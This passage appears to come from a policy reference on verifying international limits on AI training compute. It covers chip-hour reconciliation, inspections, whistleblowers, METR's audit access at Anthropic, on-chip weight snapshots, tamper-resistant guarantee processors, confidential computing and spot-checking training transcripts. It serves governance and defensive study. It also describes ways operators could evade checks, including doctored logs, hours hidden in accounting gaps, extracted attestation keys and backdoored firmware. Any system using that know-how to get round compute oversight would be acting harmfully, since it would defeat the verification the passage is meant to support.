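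Scher proposes that high-risk organisations also keep meeting notes and code changes, and give inspectors selected records on request. Inspectors can also compare a company's records with its product releases. If a company launches a much better model and its files show no training run that could have produced it, the company would need to explain how the model was made.

### Making the hours add up

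An inspector can count the chips at a declared site, and the records have to match that total. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, states the general principle that the more of a known, limited resource the operator fully accounts for, the less can be left over for prohibited work.

For a site with 50,000 H100s over a 30-day month (720 hours), the reconciliation might look like this:

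- Available: 50,000 × 720 = 36 million chip-hours
- Explained by the logs: 33 million chip-hours
- Unexplained: 3 million chip-hours, or about 8%

At 40% utilisation, the missing hours could hold

3 × 10⁶ × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Records that explain 92% of the total leave room for four prohibited training runs in a single month, because the unexplained 8% is more than four times a threshold of 10²⁴. The same coverage would look fairly good in most kinds of accounting.

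The operator may have an innocent explanation. Three million chip-hours is equivalent to about 4,200 chips sitting idle for a month, or the whole site sitting idle for two and a half days. Chips sit idle when they break and wait for parts, when engineers take racks out of service to update software or fix the cooling, and when a job crashes and nobody has restarted it yet. Cloud companies also hold some capacity in reserve. A scheduler log doesn't record any of this time as work.

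An inspector can check repair claims against records. A repair ticket should have a serial number and dates, and the manufacturer should have its own record of any chip returned to it. The inspector can also pick tickets at random and ask to see the chips. Location checks can show that a repair log is wrong, if a chip answered a ping at a time when the log says it was disassembled. The lack of an answer is much weaker evidence that a chip was being repaired, since an operator can disconnect a working chip from the outside network.

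Idle time is harder to check, because a chip that did nothing leaves much the same record as a chip whose work nobody logged. The operator could agree to switch off unused chips, which would at least give inspectors something to observe. Otherwise, inspectors need a measure of the site's total work that doesn't come from the operator's logs, such as its electricity use.

The precision the verifier needs depends on the threshold. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or 1.9% of this site's monthly total, so the verifier would have to account for more than 98% of the hours from the records to rule one out. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 19%, so ordinary bookkeeping might be enough. The site can't reach 10²⁶ in a month. These figures depend on the assumed speed. If the operator trained with lower-precision arithmetic at twice the speed, it could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations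 in the same 3 million hours.

Small gaps also add up. An operator that left 1.9% of its hours unexplained every month would stay just under the threshold of 10²⁴ operations each time, but over a year the gaps could total 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier that started again from zero every month would miss this, so verifiers have to carry unexplained hours forward.

Even a gap of zero is not conclusive, because the reconciliation accepts the explained hours without checking them. If the log assigns 20 million chip-hours to a chatbot that needed only 17 million, the other 3 million are still unexplained, but they are counted as chatbot use. To catch this, the verifier has to know how many hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues list that as an open research problem: given a workload and a description of the cluster, estimate the best utilisation the operator could have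 achieved.

### What inspectors would do on site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate inspections for data centres and for the companies that develop AI. At data centres, inspectors would read serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, work out whether the site's total computing speed is within any agreed limit, and examine the records and transcripts of large training runs. At the developer's offices, they would audit documents, interview key staff, and possibly review code.

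Inspections of chemical plants suggest how a visit might run. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons begin with a tour, draw up a detailed plan, inspect the plant physically and then review its records. Inspectors at an AI data centre could sensibly follow a similar order and count the chips before opening the logs, since the count determines how many chip-hours the logs should cover.

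Wasil and colleagues describe three ways to schedule visits. Periodic inspections are the least intrusive. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 a year. Under continuous monitoring, inspectors stay at the site permanently. Challenge inspections happen at short notice when somebody suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand one at any facility in any member state, and the host can't refuse, but Scher notes that no country has yet done so.

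For the organisations most capable of breaking the rules, Scher suggests full-time resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher considers record-keeping with disclosure on request easier to introduce and more acceptable to companies, but weaker as evidence. This is partly because a visiting inspector sees the files that the operator has prepared, while a resident inspector can watch people at work and ask them about discrepancies, such as heat in a hall that is supposed to be idle.

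Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs as a way to defeat data-centre inspections. They add, in a note to their summary diagram, that inspections would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorised training. So in their scheme, an inspector with only the company's files can confirm what hardware is there, but probably not what it computed.

Inspectors would also see information unrelated to compliance. Training code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a military user would have far more than trade secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and cite Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime. A complying state may therefore have reasons to refuse access, which makes a refusal hard to interpret.

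To limit the information that leaves the company, Scher proposes that an AI system read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and give the human inspectors only findings about compliance. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the system reviewed everything it should have and that nobody had manipulated it, both of which Scher considers difficult.

### Consistent records can still be incomplete

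The main weakness of company records is that they can be consistent but incomplete. They can list a job for every chip-hour, include saved weights and a data list for every declared job, and have matching totals, yet still omit a project. Repeating part of a declared run can show that its record is true, but it doesn't help reveal a run that the operator never declared.

Harack and colleagues say this is because an operator can fairly easily show that a particular team did a particular piece of work, but would find it very hard to show that no other team exists. They still recommend building verification around declarations, because these give the verifier a limited number of concrete claims to test, and searching in parallel for omissions and contradictions. A lone inspector reading files would do that search mostly by talking to people.

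A large training run needs engineers to prepare the data, write the code and deal with crashes, and they know about the run even if it is missing from the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates interviews and informant programmes as highly feasible within a year, and recommends holding the interviews in neutral settings with guarantees of safety. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. Scher suggests that an AI researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though the government's presence could also discourage the researcher from admitting anything.

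Interviews also help informants reach the verifier. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government hiding a project could physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting the verifier. If inspectors routinely interview many employees privately and in person, an informant doesn't have to initiate contact, and their interview doesn't stand out from the others.

Baker and colleagues treat informants and interviews as two separate layers of verification, each of which could support all four claims that a verifier must confirm. Both are relatively simple and have precedents. How well an informant programme works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, while the effectiveness of interviews depends on how well those people lie.

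A rough calculation shows how much the number of people matters. If each person who knew about a prohibited run had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

where *n* is the number of people who know. With 50 people it is about 64%, and with 10 it is about 18%. Real colleagues don't decide independently, and an operator planning a violation would choose loyal ones, so the true figures would probably be lower. The number who need to know may also be falling. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and a project run mostly by AI agents has few human witnesses. AI agents do have one advantage for a verifier, which is that intensive monitoring of them raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees.

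Money and protection can make people more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts its total payments since 2010 at over $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three informants exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million. For people who report on their own government, Scher suggests asylum guarantees that also cover their families. Scher and colleagues note that recital 172 of the EU's AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

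Scher also considers requiring several employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that the organisation is doing no prohibited work. This is modelled on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives to certify their company's financial reports and imposes criminal penalties for false statements. Such statements require few resources, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They may work better on an ordinary company, where an engineer asked to sign a false statement has a strong personal reason to refuse.

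### What the law asks for now

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers in the United States to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security later proposed a regulation to set up regular reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes from the episode that governments can administer compute reporting, but that nobody tested whether the reports would have been accurate or complete if a company had wanted to mislead.

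The EU's AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the computational resources used in training (for instance the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models directly, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

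An inspector would find this documentation useful, but it covers much less than a reconciliation needs. It describes particular models, so it can give an accurate total for each one without accounting for every hour the provider's chips ran. The duty also applies only to models placed on the EU market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own use might have no file to hand over. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are right or that companies have disclosed every relevant run.

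Cloud providers can do some of the checking for chips they rent out. In customer checks modelled on those used in banking, a provider establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it says it wants the chips for before renting out large amounts of computing power. The 2023 order required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Researchers have also proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

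If the threshold were 10²⁴ operations and the warning came at half that, a provider would act when a customer reached about 350,000 chip-hours. A customer that bought 300,000 chip-hours from each of three providers would not trigger a warning, although the chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Providers would have to share their totals to notice this, and so far commercial records don't combine data from different companies.

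A new US export rule makes the identity of cloud customers matter more. Chinese AI companies had been able to use restricted Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes part of the gap that location checks leave, since a chip in Malaysia can now require a licence because of a customer in Beijing. Like the older controls, it applies based on who is using the chips, regardless of what they compute.

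A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. For now, such access is voluntary. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

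### METR's access to Anthropic

The best evidence of what outsiders can learn from a frontier developer's internal records comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was studying how much AI sped up Anthropic's own research, which required much of the same material that an inspector enforcing a rule on training would need. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

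METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Supporting that claim requires figures for training compute over time, which Anthropic does not normally publish, so METR evidently had access to such records during its visit. A workload check would start from the same kind of records.

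Access also let METR use evidence to disagree with the company. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

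The terms of access were unusually generous for a private company. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report on the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, writes that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners that bank regulators station inside the largest banks. It gave up any veto over publication but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including information about the design of its models.

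For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

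For a rule on training, a cancelled check may matter more than the redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. Anthropic does publish a measure of its own on compute allocation, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes among three things it wants the public to be able to follow. The paper also says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. But an inspector reconciling chip-hours would be trying to establish something very close to how a company divided its compute, and under a voluntary arrangement the company could drop the question.

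A bank can't drop a question from its examiner's list, because the examiner's authority comes from law. METR depends on an invitation, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team also had a more ordinary conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

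The British Parliament has already been unable to get the full results of such a visit. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked about the basis for the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. A legislature in a friendly country therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. A rival government deciding whether to hold back its own training on the strength of such a report would want its own inspectors to see the evidence, but those are the people a developer would least want to show it to.

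## Logs kept by the chip itself

Wasil and colleagues expected that inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity, because an operator can falsify its own records. Shavit's 2023 paper gives a detailed design for such a log. The chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of whatever model is in its memory, rather than listing its jobs or counting its operations. The verifier later asks the operator to explain where that model came from.

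### How a weight snapshot works

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them into pieces (shards) and put one on each chip. Training changes every shard at every step. Shavit's design saves a chip's current shard from time to time.

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware, the low-level code that controls it, interrupts the work and briefly freezes the chip.
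2. The firmware copies the weights from the chip's memory to the server's ordinary processor (the CPU), which saves them in the operator's own long-term storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights.
4. It stores the hash in permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only when that server confirms receipt.
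5. Weeks later, the verifier reads the hash and asks the operator for the weights that produced it.

Snapshots have to happen at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could put harmless weights in memory just before each one. In Shavit's scheme, every tick of the chip's clock has the same tiny chance of triggering a snapshot, so the time since the last one doesn't help anyone predict the next.

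The hash keeps the operator's model secret, but nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same hash, so the operator has to produce the exact weights that were in memory. The operator must also supply a training transcript that accounts for those weights, and checking the transcript is a separate problem. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. The operator has to keep transcripts for small runs too, since a single shard doesn't show whether it came from a small run or a large one.

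The firmware also has to locate the weights, because different training programs put them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the operator could declare the location, and the chip could log a copy of the running code so that the verifier can check the declaration later. A more intrusive option is to run only code approved by a server that the verifier trusts, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone.

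Snapshots slow training because the chips in a run work in step, so freezing one can hold up all the others. If 100,000 chips were training a single model and each averaged one snapshot every ten days, there would be 10,000 snapshots a day, about one every nine seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for a second, the operator would lose 12% of its training time. Shavit thinks operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, and recommends taking as few snapshots as the sampling calculation allows.

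### How many chips to inspect

The verifier doesn't have to examine every chip. It needs to find only one that took part in the prohibited run and saved a snapshot of it. Shavit's formula gives the number of randomly chosen chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips inspected per monitoring period | The result |
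| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the operator has | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The calculation goes in steps. The run needs H/a ≈ 114,600 chip-days, so to finish in 30 days the operator must use at least 3,820 chips, or 3.82% of its stock. A chip that averages a snapshot every ten days has a 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part and has a snapshot to show for it is therefore

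0.0382 × 0.950 ≈ 0.0363

The chance that *s* inspections all miss is (1 − 0.0363)ˢ. For a 90% chance of detection, this has to fall to 10%:

s = log(0.1) / log(0.9637) ≈ 62

The verifier inspects about 62 chips a month out of 100,000, or 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771 because it spreads the run over a year. Running more slowly on fewer chips barely improves the operator's odds, because the operator needs only 314 chips at a time but the verifier gets twelve rounds of inspections instead of one.

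Raising the chance of detection to 99% doubles the number to 125 a month. The snapshot rate matters less, at least above a certain level. With a snapshot every day, the verifier would still need 59 inspections, but with one every hundred days it would need 231. Shavit also assumes the operator uses every chip at full speed. At the 40% utilisation assumed in earlier sections, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 24 inspections would be enough.

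The formula counts a snapshot as evidence of a violation only if it was taken after the run passed the limit, since the operator might have stopped at any earlier snapshot. The 90% guarantee therefore applies to runs that reach twice *H*. A verifier that wants the guarantee to apply at the limit itself can set *H* at half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Auditing one company at a time could also miss a shared run to which several operators each contribute a few chips, perhaps on a government's orders. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, which applies his formula to a world stock of 20 million chips, close to Epoch AI's count, and treats every chip as an H100. The run lasts a year, each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumes, and the other values are as before.

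| Run size (H) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 20 million chips | Inspectors for 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7,600 | 1,530,000 | 1,530 |
| 10²⁵ | 760 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁶ | 75 | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10²⁷ | 6 | 1,500 | 2 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. An organisation of similar size could therefore police a limit of 10²⁵ operations worldwide. Shavit reached the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions. Policing the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose would take more than five times as many inspectors.

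These totals will grow with the world's computing capacity, because the number of inspections is roughly 2.4 times the number of runs of size *H* that the whole stock of chips could complete in a year. Many chips already in the stock are faster than an H100. If the average chip were twice as fast as an H100, a limit of 10²⁵ would require about 306,000 inspections a year.

### What the inspections depend on

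All these numbers assume that every chip keeps accurate logs. For this, Shavit relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from running firmware without an approved signature. The chipmaker would sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The chip also has to reject older signed versions that don't log.

The verifier then needs evidence that a particular chip is running the right version, which attestation can provide. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The chip sends the public half of its identity key, certificates that connect the key to Nvidia, and a signed report on its state. The verifier reads the firmware version from the report, requests the reference values for that version from an Nvidia service, and compares them with the report.

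A chip that passes attestation on Monday could run different firmware on Tuesday. Baker and colleagues point out that logging works only if the firmware is present continuously, and suggest several ways to establish this. An update could permanently remove the option to turn secure boot off, or a hardware counter could record every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also send challenges at random times, although that is difficult in a data centre with no outside connection.

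Remote checks like these may be enough for an ordinary company. Shavit doesn't think they would stop a state, because an operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its protections. The design therefore depends on detecting tampering afterwards. Most physical attacks leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the manufacturer adds packaging that shows signs of tampering. Shavit assumes the operator will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. If so, the risk of detection is a useful deterrent.

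The inspector first confirms the chip's serial number, which shows that the operator still has the chip. The inspector then reads the hashes to compare them with the operator's transcripts, and checks the logging mechanism for tampering. The inspection can take place in the data centre, but an operator that doesn't want foreign inspectors inside could instead send the sampled servers to a neutral site after removing storage drives and other sensitive parts.

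Random sampling also requires a complete registry. If the 3,820 chips in the worked example were all missing from it, the verifier could never select one, however many registered chips it inspected.

### Chips and work outside the log

By 2023, when Shavit wrote, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade or even find some of these chips, and the system cannot reliably detect runs small enough to fit within their combined capacity. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones got faster, which is reasonable for a limit near the frontier but less reassuring for a low, fixed cap. At 40% utilisation, 80 unmonitored H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in a year.

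AI chips also run non-AI work, such as climate modelling. A memory snapshot from a climate simulation contains no model weights, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell such a job from training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt. The verifier could then confirm only that no prohibited training took place on the chips the operator had enrolled, and would have to press the operator to enrol a larger share of its chips over time. Inference is easier to include, because the model's weights are in memory and the chip can snapshot them as it does during training.

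The problem is harder if the chipmaker is on the operator's side. The chipmaker writes and signs the firmware, holds the keys, and supplies the reference values for attestation, so it could approve a version with a hidden way to disable logging. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes Nvidia's attestation as strong but dependent on trust in the vendor's keys. An American regulator checking an American company can probably accept that dependence. But in an agreement between the United States and China, Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's signature on chips in American data centres, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's on chips in Chinese ones.

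Baker and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this dependence. The verifier could take over the authority to approve firmware by revoking the designer's key. The two sides could also produce the reference values together, by simulating a compliant start-up on equipment they both trust. To check the hardware, the verifier would strip a random sample of chips layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the disclosed design. This destroys the sampled chips, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The verifier would also have to make sure the disclosed design contains no backdoor.

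Outsiders know too little about the relevant systems to do this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that Nvidia's security architecture is difficult for independent researchers to analyse because it is proprietary and detailed specifications are scarce. Shavit recommended open-source security components for this reason and noted that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one such design, Caliptra.

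### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose verification inside the chip that covers more than weight snapshots. When an operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The chip's system software checks the declaration against the code and data it observes. The chip then signs a certificate, which might state that a particular model came from particular code and training data.

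An operator could try to withhold an incriminating certificate, so the verifier needs to know that it has every certificate. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, or it could limit its own performance until the verifier confirms receipt. Alternatively, each certificate could include the chip-hours that the job used, so that the verifier could add them up and compare the total with the site's capacity. This would be similar to reconciling company records, except that the chips would have signed the entries.

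On-chip logging gives the verifier the most direct view of what a chip computes among the six approaches that Baker and colleagues compare, but it also has what they call "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Because the same chip does the work and keeps the log, stronger security can slow the chip or delay its release, and manufacturers have commercial reasons to avoid both. Flaws in finished hardware are usually permanent. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many AI chips.

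Comparable features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected computing technologies. But Apple has made its phones much harder to break into since the early 2010s, when unofficial modifications were common. Chip security can evidently improve when a manufacturer has a strong reason to work on it.

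### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another response is to have a separate, simpler component do the checking. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in *Part II* of a three-part study. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from physical interference. The guarantee processor can check the work locally and release only a signed statement that the chip complied, so the operator's data doesn't have to leave the device.

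This arrangement partly addresses the problem of a colluding chipmaker. A guarantee processor can be far simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that one compromised supplier couldn't falsify a check.

The guarantee processor could take snapshots of the AI chip's memory, as in Shavit's design, or monitor the chip's instructions, network traffic or power use. The processor's rules could change after installation if enough of the designated parties approved the update, so a verifier could lower a compute threshold without replacing the hardware.

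The strength an enclosure needs depends on its purpose. An enclosure used to verify past work only has to show signs of tampering, because inspectors will visit later. One used to guarantee future work has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the checks. Banks and other users of cryptography already buy small devices with enclosures of this kind, and Petrie and Aarne count four that hold the highest rating under the American standard, FIPS 140. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but it is unclear how they would fare against a state. AI chips also produce much more heat than these devices, and an enclosure has to let that heat out.

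Building such a system into new AI chips gives the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing it into all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding a device to existing servers would be faster, but the device might be easier for an attacker to disconnect. A firmware update would be faster still, but it would rely on the security the chips already have.

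Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. They mentioned an existing prototype that measures power use. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated on-chip metering, including designs with a guarantee processor, as "requires R&D", and cited an assessment that no functional prototypes existed. It also reported an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that widespread deployment would take another four years.

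The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates adapting these as the cheapest way to meter compute, but the weakest against a determined opponent, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Even accurate counters wouldn't show by themselves whether a model had crossed a compute threshold, because they count each chip's operations without showing which model those operations went into. Snapshots connect the operations to a model, so the two methods would work better together.

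### Confidential computing in current chips

Confidential computing is the closest thing to these proposals in commercial use. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers it on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. It encrypts data and isolates a job from the rest of the machine, so a cloud company can run a customer's model without being able to read it. Attestation lets the customer check the chip and its software first. A verifier could also use attestation to confirm that a particular program ran as declared.

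Confidential computing now reduces performance only modestly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight B200 chips. It reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference and by 10 to 13% for training, where the chips have to encrypt far more traffic between them. A 10% reduction is still a considerable expense for a company that spends a billion dollars on training. Asad and Grunseid measured only the effect on performance and assumed that the protection was secure.

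Nvidia is also extending the protection to larger systems. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. The abstract of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) describes the difficulty of attesting dozens of devices as a single trusted system, and says the company is applying the same methods to fleet monitoring. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of such racks. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne calls the existing technologies a patchwork, and proposes extending them to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could check.

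Confidential computing by itself doesn't produce a complete log. Petrie and Aarne note that it makes workload records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software without it. Some of its privacy protections also interfere with monitoring. An add-on guarantee processor might take its snapshots by reading the AI chip's memory directly, but confidential computing blocks other devices from doing this. Asad and Grunseid found that it also disables the usual tools for recording what a chip is running. A verifier would need a version that protects the operator's secrets from outsiders but allows the agreed checks.

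Research prototypes show what is possible when the hardware is trustworthy. AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), records hashes of intermediate states while a company fine-tunes a model for a client. The client then picks parts of the run, and the system repeats them in protected hardware to check whether the results match. This is close to Shavit's plan, except that the company's own software records the states, and nothing forces the company to record a run it wants to hide. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses Intel CPUs and H100s to attest to properties of large models, but it assumes the H100 is trustworthy and does not consider physical attacks.

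Physical attacks are the main concern when the operator owns the building. In TEE.Fail, an attack reported in October 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines (The Hacker News, 2025). They used the keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing and could run AI workloads without its protections. A valid attestation report may therefore come from a machine that isn't doing what the report describes. Because the keys came from the server's CPU, checking only the AI chip for damage would not be enough. Inspectors would have to examine the whole server and control who can reach it between visits.

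Chip companies have never promised that their chips can withstand such attacks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover, and that Blackwell relies on the CPU for memory isolation and code verification. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against tampering by states as an open problem. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) estimated that developing this protection would take 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported the same range for on-chip mechanisms, and both figures may come from the same earlier estimate.

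In response, some researchers propose moving the log off the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that developers could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts and add to existing data centres. Guards and inspectors would make sure the equipment was installed and wired correctly, but wouldn't have to examine the inside of any chip.

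## Checking that a training record is true

A weight snapshot shows that certain weights were in a chip's memory, but not how they were produced. To find out, the verifier needs the operator's training transcript, including checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). An operator that broke the rules has a reason to supply a false transcript that describes a smaller run or less harmful data. The verifier could test the transcript by repeating the whole run, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would need as much computation as all the developers combined.

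### Repeating a few segments

Repeating only a few pieces of the run takes much less computation than repeating all of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this for ownership disputes, in which a developer wants to show that it trained a model and that someone else copied it. Training consists of many small steps, each of which processes one batch of data and adjusts the weights. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records which data went into each step. The verifier then does the following.

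1. It tests whether the starting weights look random in the way the declared settings would produce.
2. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ.
3. For each pair, it loads Wᵢ and trains for *k* steps on the recorded data, which gives its own result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.
4. It accepts the segment if the two results are close enough, ‖W′ᵢ₊ₖ − Wᵢ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because two honest repetitions rarely give identical weights. Jia and colleagues measured the difference on small image-recognition networks. When they repeated a single step on the smaller network, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two models trained independently. When they repeated all 78,000 steps, small errors built up to about 96% of that distance. The verifier would therefore learn very little from repeating the whole run, even if it had the computing power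 to do so. Segments have to be short enough for honest errors to stay well below δ. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough in these experiments, and many developers already save that often.

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and 50 of them are false. If the verifier repeats *n* segments chosen at random, and repeating a false segment always exposes it, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

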